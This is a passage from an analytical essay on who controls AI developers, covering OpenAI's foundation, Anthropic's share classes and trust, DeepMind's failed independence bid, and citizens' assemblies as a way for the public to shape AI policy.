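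In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever holdings in protest. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats, several leading safety researchers left, and he is still in charge.

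Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement, but the directors caused only part of that loss. In the week of the announcement, Unilever also warned investors that rising costs would squeeze its profits, and in January 2022 its attempt to buy a large consumer health business upset them again. The comparison with OpenAI is also flawed, because nobody knows what would have happened if the board had done nothing, and some of the researchers might have left anyway.

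The argument is more convincing as advice about design. Investors have a strong reason to bypass a body that can impose any cost on them and that they can't remove. Fried therefore prefers a body that investors can abolish by a large enough majority, because its members will then avoid going too far. That may well avoid conflict with investors, but it may not protect anyone else if the decisions that matter most for safety are also the ones investors would find intolerable.

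### The OpenAI Foundation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware, whose law governs the company, and California, where it has its headquarters, examined the plan. Both could invoke a charity's duty to keep to its stated purposes, as Becerra had done against the sale of .org when he was California's attorney general. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after talking to both offices and to civic leaders.

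The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. In return for not opposing the change, the attorneys general obtained a set of commitments:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits.
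- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair has no seat on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see what its directors see.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

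This arrangement is better than the one that failed in 2023. The chair of the safety committee no longer has to rely on what the chief executive chooses to mention, and the default on safety questions favours the mission. The weak point is that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, according to Gioino, so the supervisors and the supervised are mostly the same people. Suppose the Foundation has eight directors and six also serve on the company's board. If the other two wanted the Foundation to replace the company's directors over a safety dispute, they would have to persuade at least three of those six to vote against a board they belonged to.

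Fried thinks the new directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, though he doubts they will do anything drastic soon. Gioino's claim that Altman selected the current board himself seems too strong, since D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, was still a director when the restructuring took effect. But the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and no investor, employee or member of the public has a vote. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, which Fried considers minor because the commitments to the attorneys general remain.

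Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, has challenged the nonprofit from outside in two ways. In February 2025 a group he led offered $97.4 billion for its assets, and the board unanimously refused. This shows that the board can resist an outside buyer, but it had the support of OpenAI's chief executive and main investor. Musk had also sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming that they had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them, and on 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk. The case was about whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the Foundation could overrule Altman today.

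A stock market listing may put the arrangement under more strain. OpenAI had still not listed when Anthropic did in November 2026. Fried expects that if investors offer a low price because of the Foundation's powers, OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreement. They could refuse, but each new holder of either office would also have to be willing to refuse.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

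Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, amended the filing on 2 November, and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. That was more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in its base offering in June, but less than SpaceX's total of $85.7 billion after its underwriters sold extra shares.

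Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls its governance "novel". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it uses five classes of shares to separate voting power from the right to profit.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
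| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | One share, held by the seven co-founders through a company called Founder LLC | General matters, 50.1% in total | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

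General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust and the co-founders can therefore elect the whole board between them. Anthropic warns in the filing that the votes of people who buy Class A shares will generally not affect any result.

The seven co-founders (Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah) decide by majority how to cast their 50.1%. Any four of them therefore control the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that if the co-founders can't reach a majority, their share follows the way the Class A votes split. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. So the group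 could shrink to three people, and any two of them would control the general vote of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

Anthropic's co-founders will probably keep control of the company while owning much less of it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, which total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Afterwards they would own about 2% of Anthropic but still cast 50.1% of the general vote, which new share issues can't dilute either. This weakens the suspicion that they will put their own profits first, but it also means they would bear very little of the loss if they ran the company badly.

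Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and they have influence even without votes. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is more than three and a half times the combined total of its September cash and the listing proceeds. Nvidia and Broadcom, which sell AI chips, were among the companies that bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

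Commitments to pay for computing could restrain the company's directors more than any shareholder vote. If the board delayed a model for six months, the company would lose revenue but still have to pay for the computing. Dependence on suppliers can therefore capture a board even if the suppliers never ask for anything.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its board picked the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 the trust had four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

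Critics have questioned the trustees' expertise in AI safety. Kingston, a business ethics professor, wrote before Stubbs joined that the trustees seemed well placed to judge foreign policy and economic disruption but less so to judge whether people might lose control of AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire advisers, but a trustee who can't tell whether a safety test is any good will depend heavily on whoever explains it.

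The trust can't manage the company or dismiss its chief executive. It can only elect and remove directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To remove Amodei against his will, the trustees would need four directors willing to vote for it and would have to replace any who refused. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the trustees get advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party. This gives the trust's directors time to object, but the notice covers much less than a director or an embedded evaluator could see.

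A trust with the power to elect a majority of the board can still lose that majority if it neglects to fill a seat. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by its trust had become a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned on 22 May, which left the board evenly split between three of the trust's directors and three others. Under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive broke ties. The trust's majority had lasted 38 days, and loops reported in early October that the seat was still empty. Outsiders couldn't be sure which directors the trust had chosen. Kingston thought its majority probably included Daniela Amodei, while loops worked out by elimination that it must have included Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

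How the trust can be ended has been the hardest thing to find out. When Anthropic created the trust, it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this let shareholders overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried largely accepts this account of the rule but thinks it makes the arrangement workable, since the trustees "can't go too far".

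How far trustees can go against shareholders' interests depends on the share of votes needed to abolish the trust. Suppose the largest loss that shareholders would tolerate before voting to abolish it is spread evenly from zero to 20% of the value of their shares. Trustees could then impose a loss of up to 10% if abolition took a simple majority, or up to 17% if it took 85% of the votes. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an older certificate had two routes for changing the trust's rights, one of which had an 85% threshold. A LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* adds that such a change also needed the approval of 75% of the board, which would have been hard to get once the trust chose most of the directors.

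By October 2026 the rules had changed, and the newer certificate that loops examined barred anyone from converting the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Any power shareholders had to dissolve the trust would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by then.

Mowshowitz, who read the registration statement two days after Anthropic filed it, concluded that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the listing moved Fried's kill switch from outside investors, who would have used it to protect their money, to the company's managers and staff, whose decisions the trust exists to check. They might be less likely than investors to abolish the trust over a costly delay, but they would be the most likely to abolish it if the trustees tried to dismiss Amodei. At OpenAI, founders and staff together defeated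 the board even though they had no such switch.

### Stewardship or a power grab

Anthropic defends the co-founders' share as protection for its mission. It describes the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price. Without the share, a hostile buyer could acquire enough Class A stock to elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose. A Reuters story on KSL connects this with the company's long-standing fear that its technology will fall into the wrong hands. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the plan spreads power among seven people, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated it in Musk. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic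 CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

Critics of this arrangement charge that seven people used the listing to grab control that nobody can take back. Protos calls seven a worryingly small number and says that public shareholders must take the founders' fitness on faith. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, grants that the structure may protect long-term research from impatient investors, but objects that it leaves a small group in charge of decisions on safety and access for years.

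Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, certain early investors elected one, and the trust elected four. The trust still elects four, and the co-founders' share now decides the other three. The founders therefore took a board seat from investors, along with the final say on general matters, but left the trust's share of the board unchanged. If "power grab" means weakening the body that was meant to restrain them, the accusation rests on Mowshowitz's reading of the rules for overruling the trust. On his reading, the founders can do so only together with the employees.

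Founders who keep control aren't unusual. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed slightly. That may reassure investors, but it doesn't show whether founders treat outsiders well. The returns may also be higher simply because successful founders are better placed to demand control.

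The promise not to bend to pressure also has a problem, because the co-founders' share can block a hostile shareholder but gives them no reason to listen to a trustee who thinks they are wrong. Anthropic used an exemption under Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the board committee that handles nominations and corporate governance, a job those rules normally reserve for independent directors. The exemption is available because the trust elects a majority of the board, so an arrangement meant to make the company more independent of its managers has let one of them onto this committee.

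### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to set up an outside check after they had sold their company. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders had asked for an ethics board as part of the deal, but Google never published its membership. They then negotiated for years over a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they wanted the kind used by nonprofit groups, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google refused, and the talks ended that year.

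DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. Google owned the company and its technology, and funded research that lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. No trust or foundation controls Google DeepMind, so the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, has final authority. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold just over half the votes that elect that board. At Anthropic the equivalent group has at least seven people and elects only a minority of the board.

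DeepMind's failure suggests that a check has to be put in place before a parent company owns everything, because after that the parent has no reason to give any of it up. OpenAI, by contrast, was a charity before it had investors, and Anthropic created its trust while investors were still competing to put money in.

### What outside appointment adds

A board is partly protected from investors if they can't appoint or remove its directors. OpenAI's nonprofit could turn down Musk's money, and Anthropic's public shareholders can't vote out the trust's directors. Such independence gives a board much less protection from founders and staff. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had appointed the four OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman, but he was back as CEO within five days.

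Anthropic's trust would face the same difficulty, perhaps more severely. If its directors dismissed Amodei, they would have to find a replacement whom thousands of employees would accept, while six other co-founders with half of the general vote might urge them to resist. The trustees could prepare for this without adding more trustees by having an acceptable successor in mind, paying for their own safety advice and stating publicly in advance what kinds of evidence would make them act. Suppliers could promise not to hire a company's staff away during such a dispute, though a court might consider this an illegal restraint on competition.

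As far as outsiders know, neither company's current body has overruled the chief executive on a question of safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues would count both bodies' powers as claims until somebody uses or tests them. The lack of a known case is hard to interpret, because outsiders can't distinguish a trust whose directors persuade management in private from one that never objects.

The attorneys general's intervention at OpenAI in 2025 was the clearest success for an outside check. They had power over the company without depending on it for money, information or their jobs, and the company changed its plan before they had to sue. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, so this case also comes closest to democratic control. The intervention worked because OpenAI had begun as a charity. Anthropic never was one, and Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce a public benefit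 corporation's duty to balance its purposes. At a listed company, those who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. That was about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price, a stake that any pension fund could afford but a worker replaced by the company's models could not.

None of the bodies overseeing these companies represents the wider public. The OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees are supposed to serve humanity, but the public can't choose or remove them. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund, but these Class N shares carry no votes. Anthropic's trustees could give the public some say without changing the share classes. They elect new trustees themselves and had an empty seat when the company filed to go public, so unless the trust's rules forbid it, they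 could offer a vacant seat to someone nominated by a citizens' assembly.

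## Can the public direct an AI developer?

A trustee nominated by a citizens' assembly would have one vote among Anthropic's five trustees. Other proposals would give the public much more control. Landemore and Tasioulas earlier proposed replacing OpenAI's appointed directors with an assembly drawn from all over the world, or adding such an assembly to the board. Their proposal was published by Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy. By September 2026, Landemore was calling for an assembly on how fast the whole industry should move.

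### An assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore wrote that proposal with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister. Amodei and Altman had just agreed that the industry should slow down, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to back an international slowdown, but the race continued. Landemore and Tang see a race among American labs, driven by fear of one another, within a larger race between the American and Chinese governments, driven by the same kind of fear. The labs and officials who oppose binding rules at home argue mainly that China would win, so ending the race between the governments would remove the best excuse for the race among the labs.

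They compare both races to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after one too. Here the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. The table shows one lab's payoffs, using made-up numbers.

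| | All the others slow down | At least one other races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows down | 10 | 0 |
| This lab races | 6 | 6 |

The lab should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all the others will. If it has four rivals who decide independently, it needs to be about 88% confident that each will slow down, compared with 60% for a single rival. Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion.

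This depends on the 6 in the bottom left, the payoff for racing while everyone else slows down. If it were 12, the lab would do better by racing whatever the others did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab would race even if it fully trusted its rivals. President Trump seems to see the race that way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Eunews reports that China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay with a warning about fearmongering and "vicious competition". Amodei would slow American labs only as far as their lead over China allows. These statements may be partly bargaining, but none comes from someone who is only waiting for assurance that rivals will slow down too.

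Monitoring can help even in a prisoner's dilemma if the race lasts long enough. Suppose the payoffs are monthly, and everyone goes back to racing one month after a lab cheats. The lab gains 2 in the first month and then loses 4 every month after that. It still has a reason to cheat if a one-month lead would decide the race.

Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could do some of the verifying. But the labs engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival lab or government has little reason to trust them. Their witness would be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments.

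Choosing such an assembly by lot is possible but awkward. For a global assembly on climate in 2021, organisers picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population. Local groups recruited a few candidates in each place, and a second lottery chose the 100 members. If an AI assembly of 100 matched world population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. The US government might not accept the assembly's decisions about American companies, and the Chinese government could put pressure on the 17 Chinese members. Giving the two countries equal numbers might reassure both governments more, but the assembly would no longer match world population.

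An assembly that serves as a witness doesn't need the power to give orders. A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had explained what authority a worldwide process could have. She proposed three stages. The first would use AI models to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a statement of what AI should and should never do. In the second, people would discuss the draft online. In the third, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. The result would be binding only in the sense that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is. No court could enforce it, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations and might lose access to joint research or chips. Landemore concedes that governments violate the Universal Declaration every day.

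An assembly's recommendation to slow down AI would probably have some support in the United States. In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Public opinion puts pressure on a president who wants votes, but it doesn't oblige any company to act.

### How much power has a company handed over?

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale that measures how much authority over a decision has passed from a company or government to a democratic process. The scale is modelled on the one engineers use for self-driving cars. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

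- **Level 0:** The company writes the rules alone.
- **Level 1:** The company asks the public for advice when it likes, on a question it chooses, and interprets the answer as it sees fit.
- **Level 2:** A democratic process writes finished rules. They take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** The company can't veto the rules, provided they are feasible and within the agreed subject.
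- **Level 4:** The company commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a stated condition is met, such as the planned release of a new model.
- **Level 5:** A system of democratic bodies, with checks on one another, decides when and how to hold these processes.

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. It might let the public write a model's principles (Level 4) but keep a veto over release decisions (Level 2). It can also set a time limit on a commitment, for example by making a decision binding for two years.

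The levels measure how much power a process has, so Ovadya and colleagues assess its quality separately. They ask whether participants represent the population, understand the subject and can resist manipulation, whether the company can legally bind itself, and whether the public trusts the process. They warn that moving to a higher level with a poor process can bind a company to a bad decision.

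By these definitions, Frazier's council would reach Level 3, but only over what the federal government buys. A developer that didn't want federal contracts would remain at Level 0.

### Facebook's user votes

In 2009, after an outcry over its terms of service, Facebook promised its users more control over policy than any AI developer has offered. It would hold a vote on any proposed policy change that drew more than 7,000 comments, and the result would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part. Because the comments triggered the vote automatically, the arrangement was close to Level 4 on paper.

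By late 2012 Facebook had about a billion users, so a vote needed about 300 million participants to be binding, more than twice as many people as had just voted in the American presidential election. That November the company proposed to abolish the votes. Enough users commented to force a vote on the proposal, and in December about 88% of the 668,872 people who took part rejected the changes. Turnout was below 0.1%, so the result was not binding, and Facebook made the changes.

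Facebook had a fair point about turnout. About 589,000 self-selected opponents were a poor sample of a billion users, and a well-organised campaign could have produced that many votes. But Facebook had chosen a default that made low turnout help the company, when the default could just as easily have been to keep the old rules. It had also kept the power to change the rules, so one failed vote was enough to take the system from Level 4 to Level 0. The users' directors at ICANN lost their seats in much the same way.

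A lottery solves the turnout problem, because a random sample of 1,000 people will usually come within about three percentage points of the whole population's view, and a sample of 10,000 within about one. Tang argues that assemblies of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people tend to reach the same conclusions. Sampling theory supports this for opinions people already hold, but can't guarantee it for opinions they form by talking, since one good speaker or bad briefing can lead a group to a different conclusion. Tang adds that most people would never be invited to such an assembly and would need other ways to take part.

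### What AI companies have tried

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops methods of public participation, ran the best-known experiment. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast about 38,000 votes on them. The organisers merged duplicates and lightly reworded the popular statements to form a constitution, which Anthropic used to train a research model. In some areas, that model gave less biased answers than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

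The research model therefore followed the public's rules fairly directly, but Anthropic's customers never used it. Ovadya and colleagues report that one clause went into the training of a model that Anthropic did deploy. So the exercise was at Level 1 for Claude itself.

OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* programme gave ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each in 2023 to build ways of collecting public views. OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a survey of about 1,000 Americans. Tang took the main message to be that nobody wanted OpenAI "randomly adjusting a monoculture for everyone". In 2025 the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank its models' answers, and compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. This gave the public something closer to a real decision than the grants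 had, but OpenAI still chose which of the suggested changes to make, adopting some and declining others.

Meta's consultations involved much more discussion. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to have nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discuss harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. It held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people, on how AI chatbots should behave.

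Even Meta's partner at Stanford doesn't seem to think this work opened up the company's decisions. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025), the Stanford lab's associate director, took press reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines as a reminder that a small group of people often makes such rules in private.

| Process | Who took part | What the company still decided | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
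| Facebook votes, 2009–2012 | Any user | Everything, unless 30% voted | 4 on paper, 1 in practice |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Whether to use any of it in Claude | 1 |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams and their participants | Whether to use the methods or results | 1 at most |
| Meta's forums, 2022–2024 | Nearly 6,500 people, then two groups of over 1,000 | What to do with the results | 1 |
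| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which changes to adopt | 1 |

Anthropic has since consulted about 80 times as many people as in the 2023 experiment, but without letting them write any rules. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and a few outside experts.

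### Market research or rehearsal?

Critics call these exercises market research. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, makes the fullest case. It objects that OpenAI's grantees could only advise and that their work was not connected to the company's release decisions. It also thinks OpenAI should have asked how to develop AI democratically, rather than how AI could improve democracy. The Anthropic experiment gave the public no say over nearly everything about the model, since the public's principles affected only part of its training.

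The institute also doubts that participants knew enough to contribute. One of their statements, "AI should be more convenient", gives an engineer little to act on. The institute blames the organisers for explaining too little. That criticism is fair for the 2023 experiment, but less so for Meta's forums, where people had briefing materials and discussed the questions first.

Some supporters of consultation mention commercial benefits. Rose, who works at IBM, argues that channelling public anxiety into AI governance would ease that anxiety and "boost adoption". A company that wants more customers can still listen sincerely, but a Level 1 process lets it ignore the public when people want something that would reduce adoption.

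The best reply is that nobody should give a binding vote to an untested process. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, regard the early exercises as imperfect but useful practice for more ambitious ones. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's grant programme, is more impatient. She thinks the companies lack the will to use methods that the experiments have already shown to work.

The record since 2023 supports her view. If the consultations were rehearsals, at least one company should by now have let a public process write a rule that took effect by default, but none is publicly known to have done so. Three years is a short time for a new institution, but it is long enough for a company to say what result would persuade it to move up to Level 2. If a company won't say, its consultations are hard to distinguish from market research.

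The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests some ways to give the public more influence over an AI developer. A council of experts and members of the public, with rotating membership, could hold a seat on the company's board. Or it could have a contract with the company, like the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions. On a board of seven, the council would have one vote, and the other six members could outvote it. A contract could give the council the final decision on a narrow subject, at least until the contract expired. *Shared Code* also describes a "golden share", which would give an outside organisation a veto to stop the company if it violated its mission in certain ways. But it doesn't require the council's own decisions to be binding.

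### Do governments follow citizens' assemblies?

Governments have more experience with citizens' assemblies than companies do, and Landemore cites the Irish and French ones as proof that they work. Those assemblies produced clear recommendations, but the results varied widely.

Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which began in 2012, had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79% of its members backed same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion in a much wider range of circumstances. In 2018, 66% of voters agreed to repeal the constitutional ban.

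Some lesser-known recommendations were never adopted. The Convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but the government never held the referendum. Voters rejected another of its proposals, to lower the minimum age for presidents, by almost three to one. A third assembly recommended replacing the constitution's language about a woman's life within the home. The government put its own, weaker wording on care to voters in March 2024, and 74% of them rejected it.

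In France, Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly selected citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. He promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. They made 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and his government weakened many others. For example, the citizens wanted to ban domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but a 2021 law banned them only where it took less than two and a half. The citizens later met again and graded the government's response, giving it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

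None of these assemblies could bind a government, so all of them were at Level 1. The Irish successes each concerned a yes-or-no question that voters could settle, and the referendum gave the result legal force. An AI assembly might lack both advantages. A plan for regulating AI developers would look more like the French list, with dozens of technical measures that companies could lobby against one at a time.

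Taiwan's experience is more encouraging and more relevant. In 2024, when Tang was digital minister, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do about fraudulent online adverts, many of which used AI to impersonate famous people. It then chose a representative group of 447 people to deliberate online in groups of about ten. Tang reports that 85% of them agreed with the final package, and the rest said they could live with it. Several parties supported the resulting legislation, and impersonation adverts fell by 94% within a year. This is the organiser's own account, and the assembly's contribution is unclear because legislators might have passed the law, which included penalties, without it. But the public did influence large technology companies through a legislature that could punish them.

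The oldest example comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how the city responded in 1976 to Harvard's plan for a laboratory to work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. A board of ordinary citizens, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, heard evidence for months, then allowed the research under safeguards much like those scientists had recommended at a conference the year before. The city had suspended the riskier experiments while the board worked, so the delay burdened the researchers more than the public.

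The Observer credits these rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to Cambridge, but the presence of Harvard and MIT is at least as good an explanation. The case does show that laypeople can handle a frightening technical subject without simply banning it. However, Cambridge had authority over a building within its boundaries, while an AI developer can often train its next model elsewhere.

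A temporary assembly is also easy to ignore once it dissolves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation, and should look at the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. The French case supports that criticism, because the 150 citizens could grade the government but had no party, union or voters of their own to punish it with. An assembly on AI would probably need lasting allies, and some of them would be the organised groups that a lottery was meant to bypass.

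### Ways to capture an assembly

A lottery gives weaker protection when people can refuse to serve. Suppose that 20% of the population is very worried about AI, and that 6% of these people accept an invitation compared with 2% of everyone else. The worried group would then make up 43% of the volunteers. Balancing the final group by age, sex and region wouldn't necessarily correct this. Organisers can also balance it by attitude, as those of Britain's climate assembly did in 2020, but then somebody has to choose which attitudes to include.

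Rules for reaching agreement can also protect a company from its critics. In Taiwan, as Tang describes it, participants had to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea could go forward. That rewards proposals with broad appeal. But if 5% of people would refuse any rule that hurt a particular company, about 40% of tables of ten would contain at least one of them, and the critics' ideas would fail at those tables even if the company bribed nobody.

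Assemblies also depend on whoever briefs them, and members of Frazier's council would spend three months in briefings before their terms began. Organisers could let members discuss their values before meeting any experts, then bring in several expert teams that disagree with one another. This approach works best for questions that don't depend on a single technical estimate. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and afterwards review whether institutions acted legitimately. Such an assembly wouldn't have to diagnose a faulty model within hours, but it would still need honest evidence about what had happened.

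Landemore's first stage carries the greatest risk from organisers, because the companies' own models would question the public and summarise the answers. She admits that these models aren't neutral, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. It found some models more secular or more individualist than any of those countries. Using several models would help if they had different biases, but a few labs would still control them all. Members who vote on the final text, as in Taiwan, can reject a bad summary but may not notice what it left out. Independent researchers would need access to the original answers to check for omissions.

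Finally, the choice of question limits what an assembly can decide. An assembly asked how a chatbot should discuss politics can't decide whether the company should build a more powerful one. At Level 3, the assembly's answer is binding but the company still picks the question, so it could give the assembly binding power over minor matters and keep major ones off the agenda. Level 4 limits this by fixing in advance what triggers an assembly and what subject it addresses.

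Belgium's small German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have served on earlier citizens' assemblies, choose the topics for new ones. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain any it rejects. A similar council could decide which questions about an AI developer the public should take up, but it would need staff to research them, and those staff should not depend on the developer for their pay or their next job.

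## Who would control a body set above the companies?

One reason to put a single body above all the AI companies is that a developer that let a citizens' council decide its hardest questions could still lose customers to a rival that consulted nobody. By July 2026, the heads of three AI companies wanted such a body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block the release of AI models from the agency's first day. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers pay for and the federal government oversees. Sam Altman wants one modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

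A body set above the companies could be captured as easily as a company's own board. Much depends on who appoints and pays its inspectors, and who can act when they find something wrong.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

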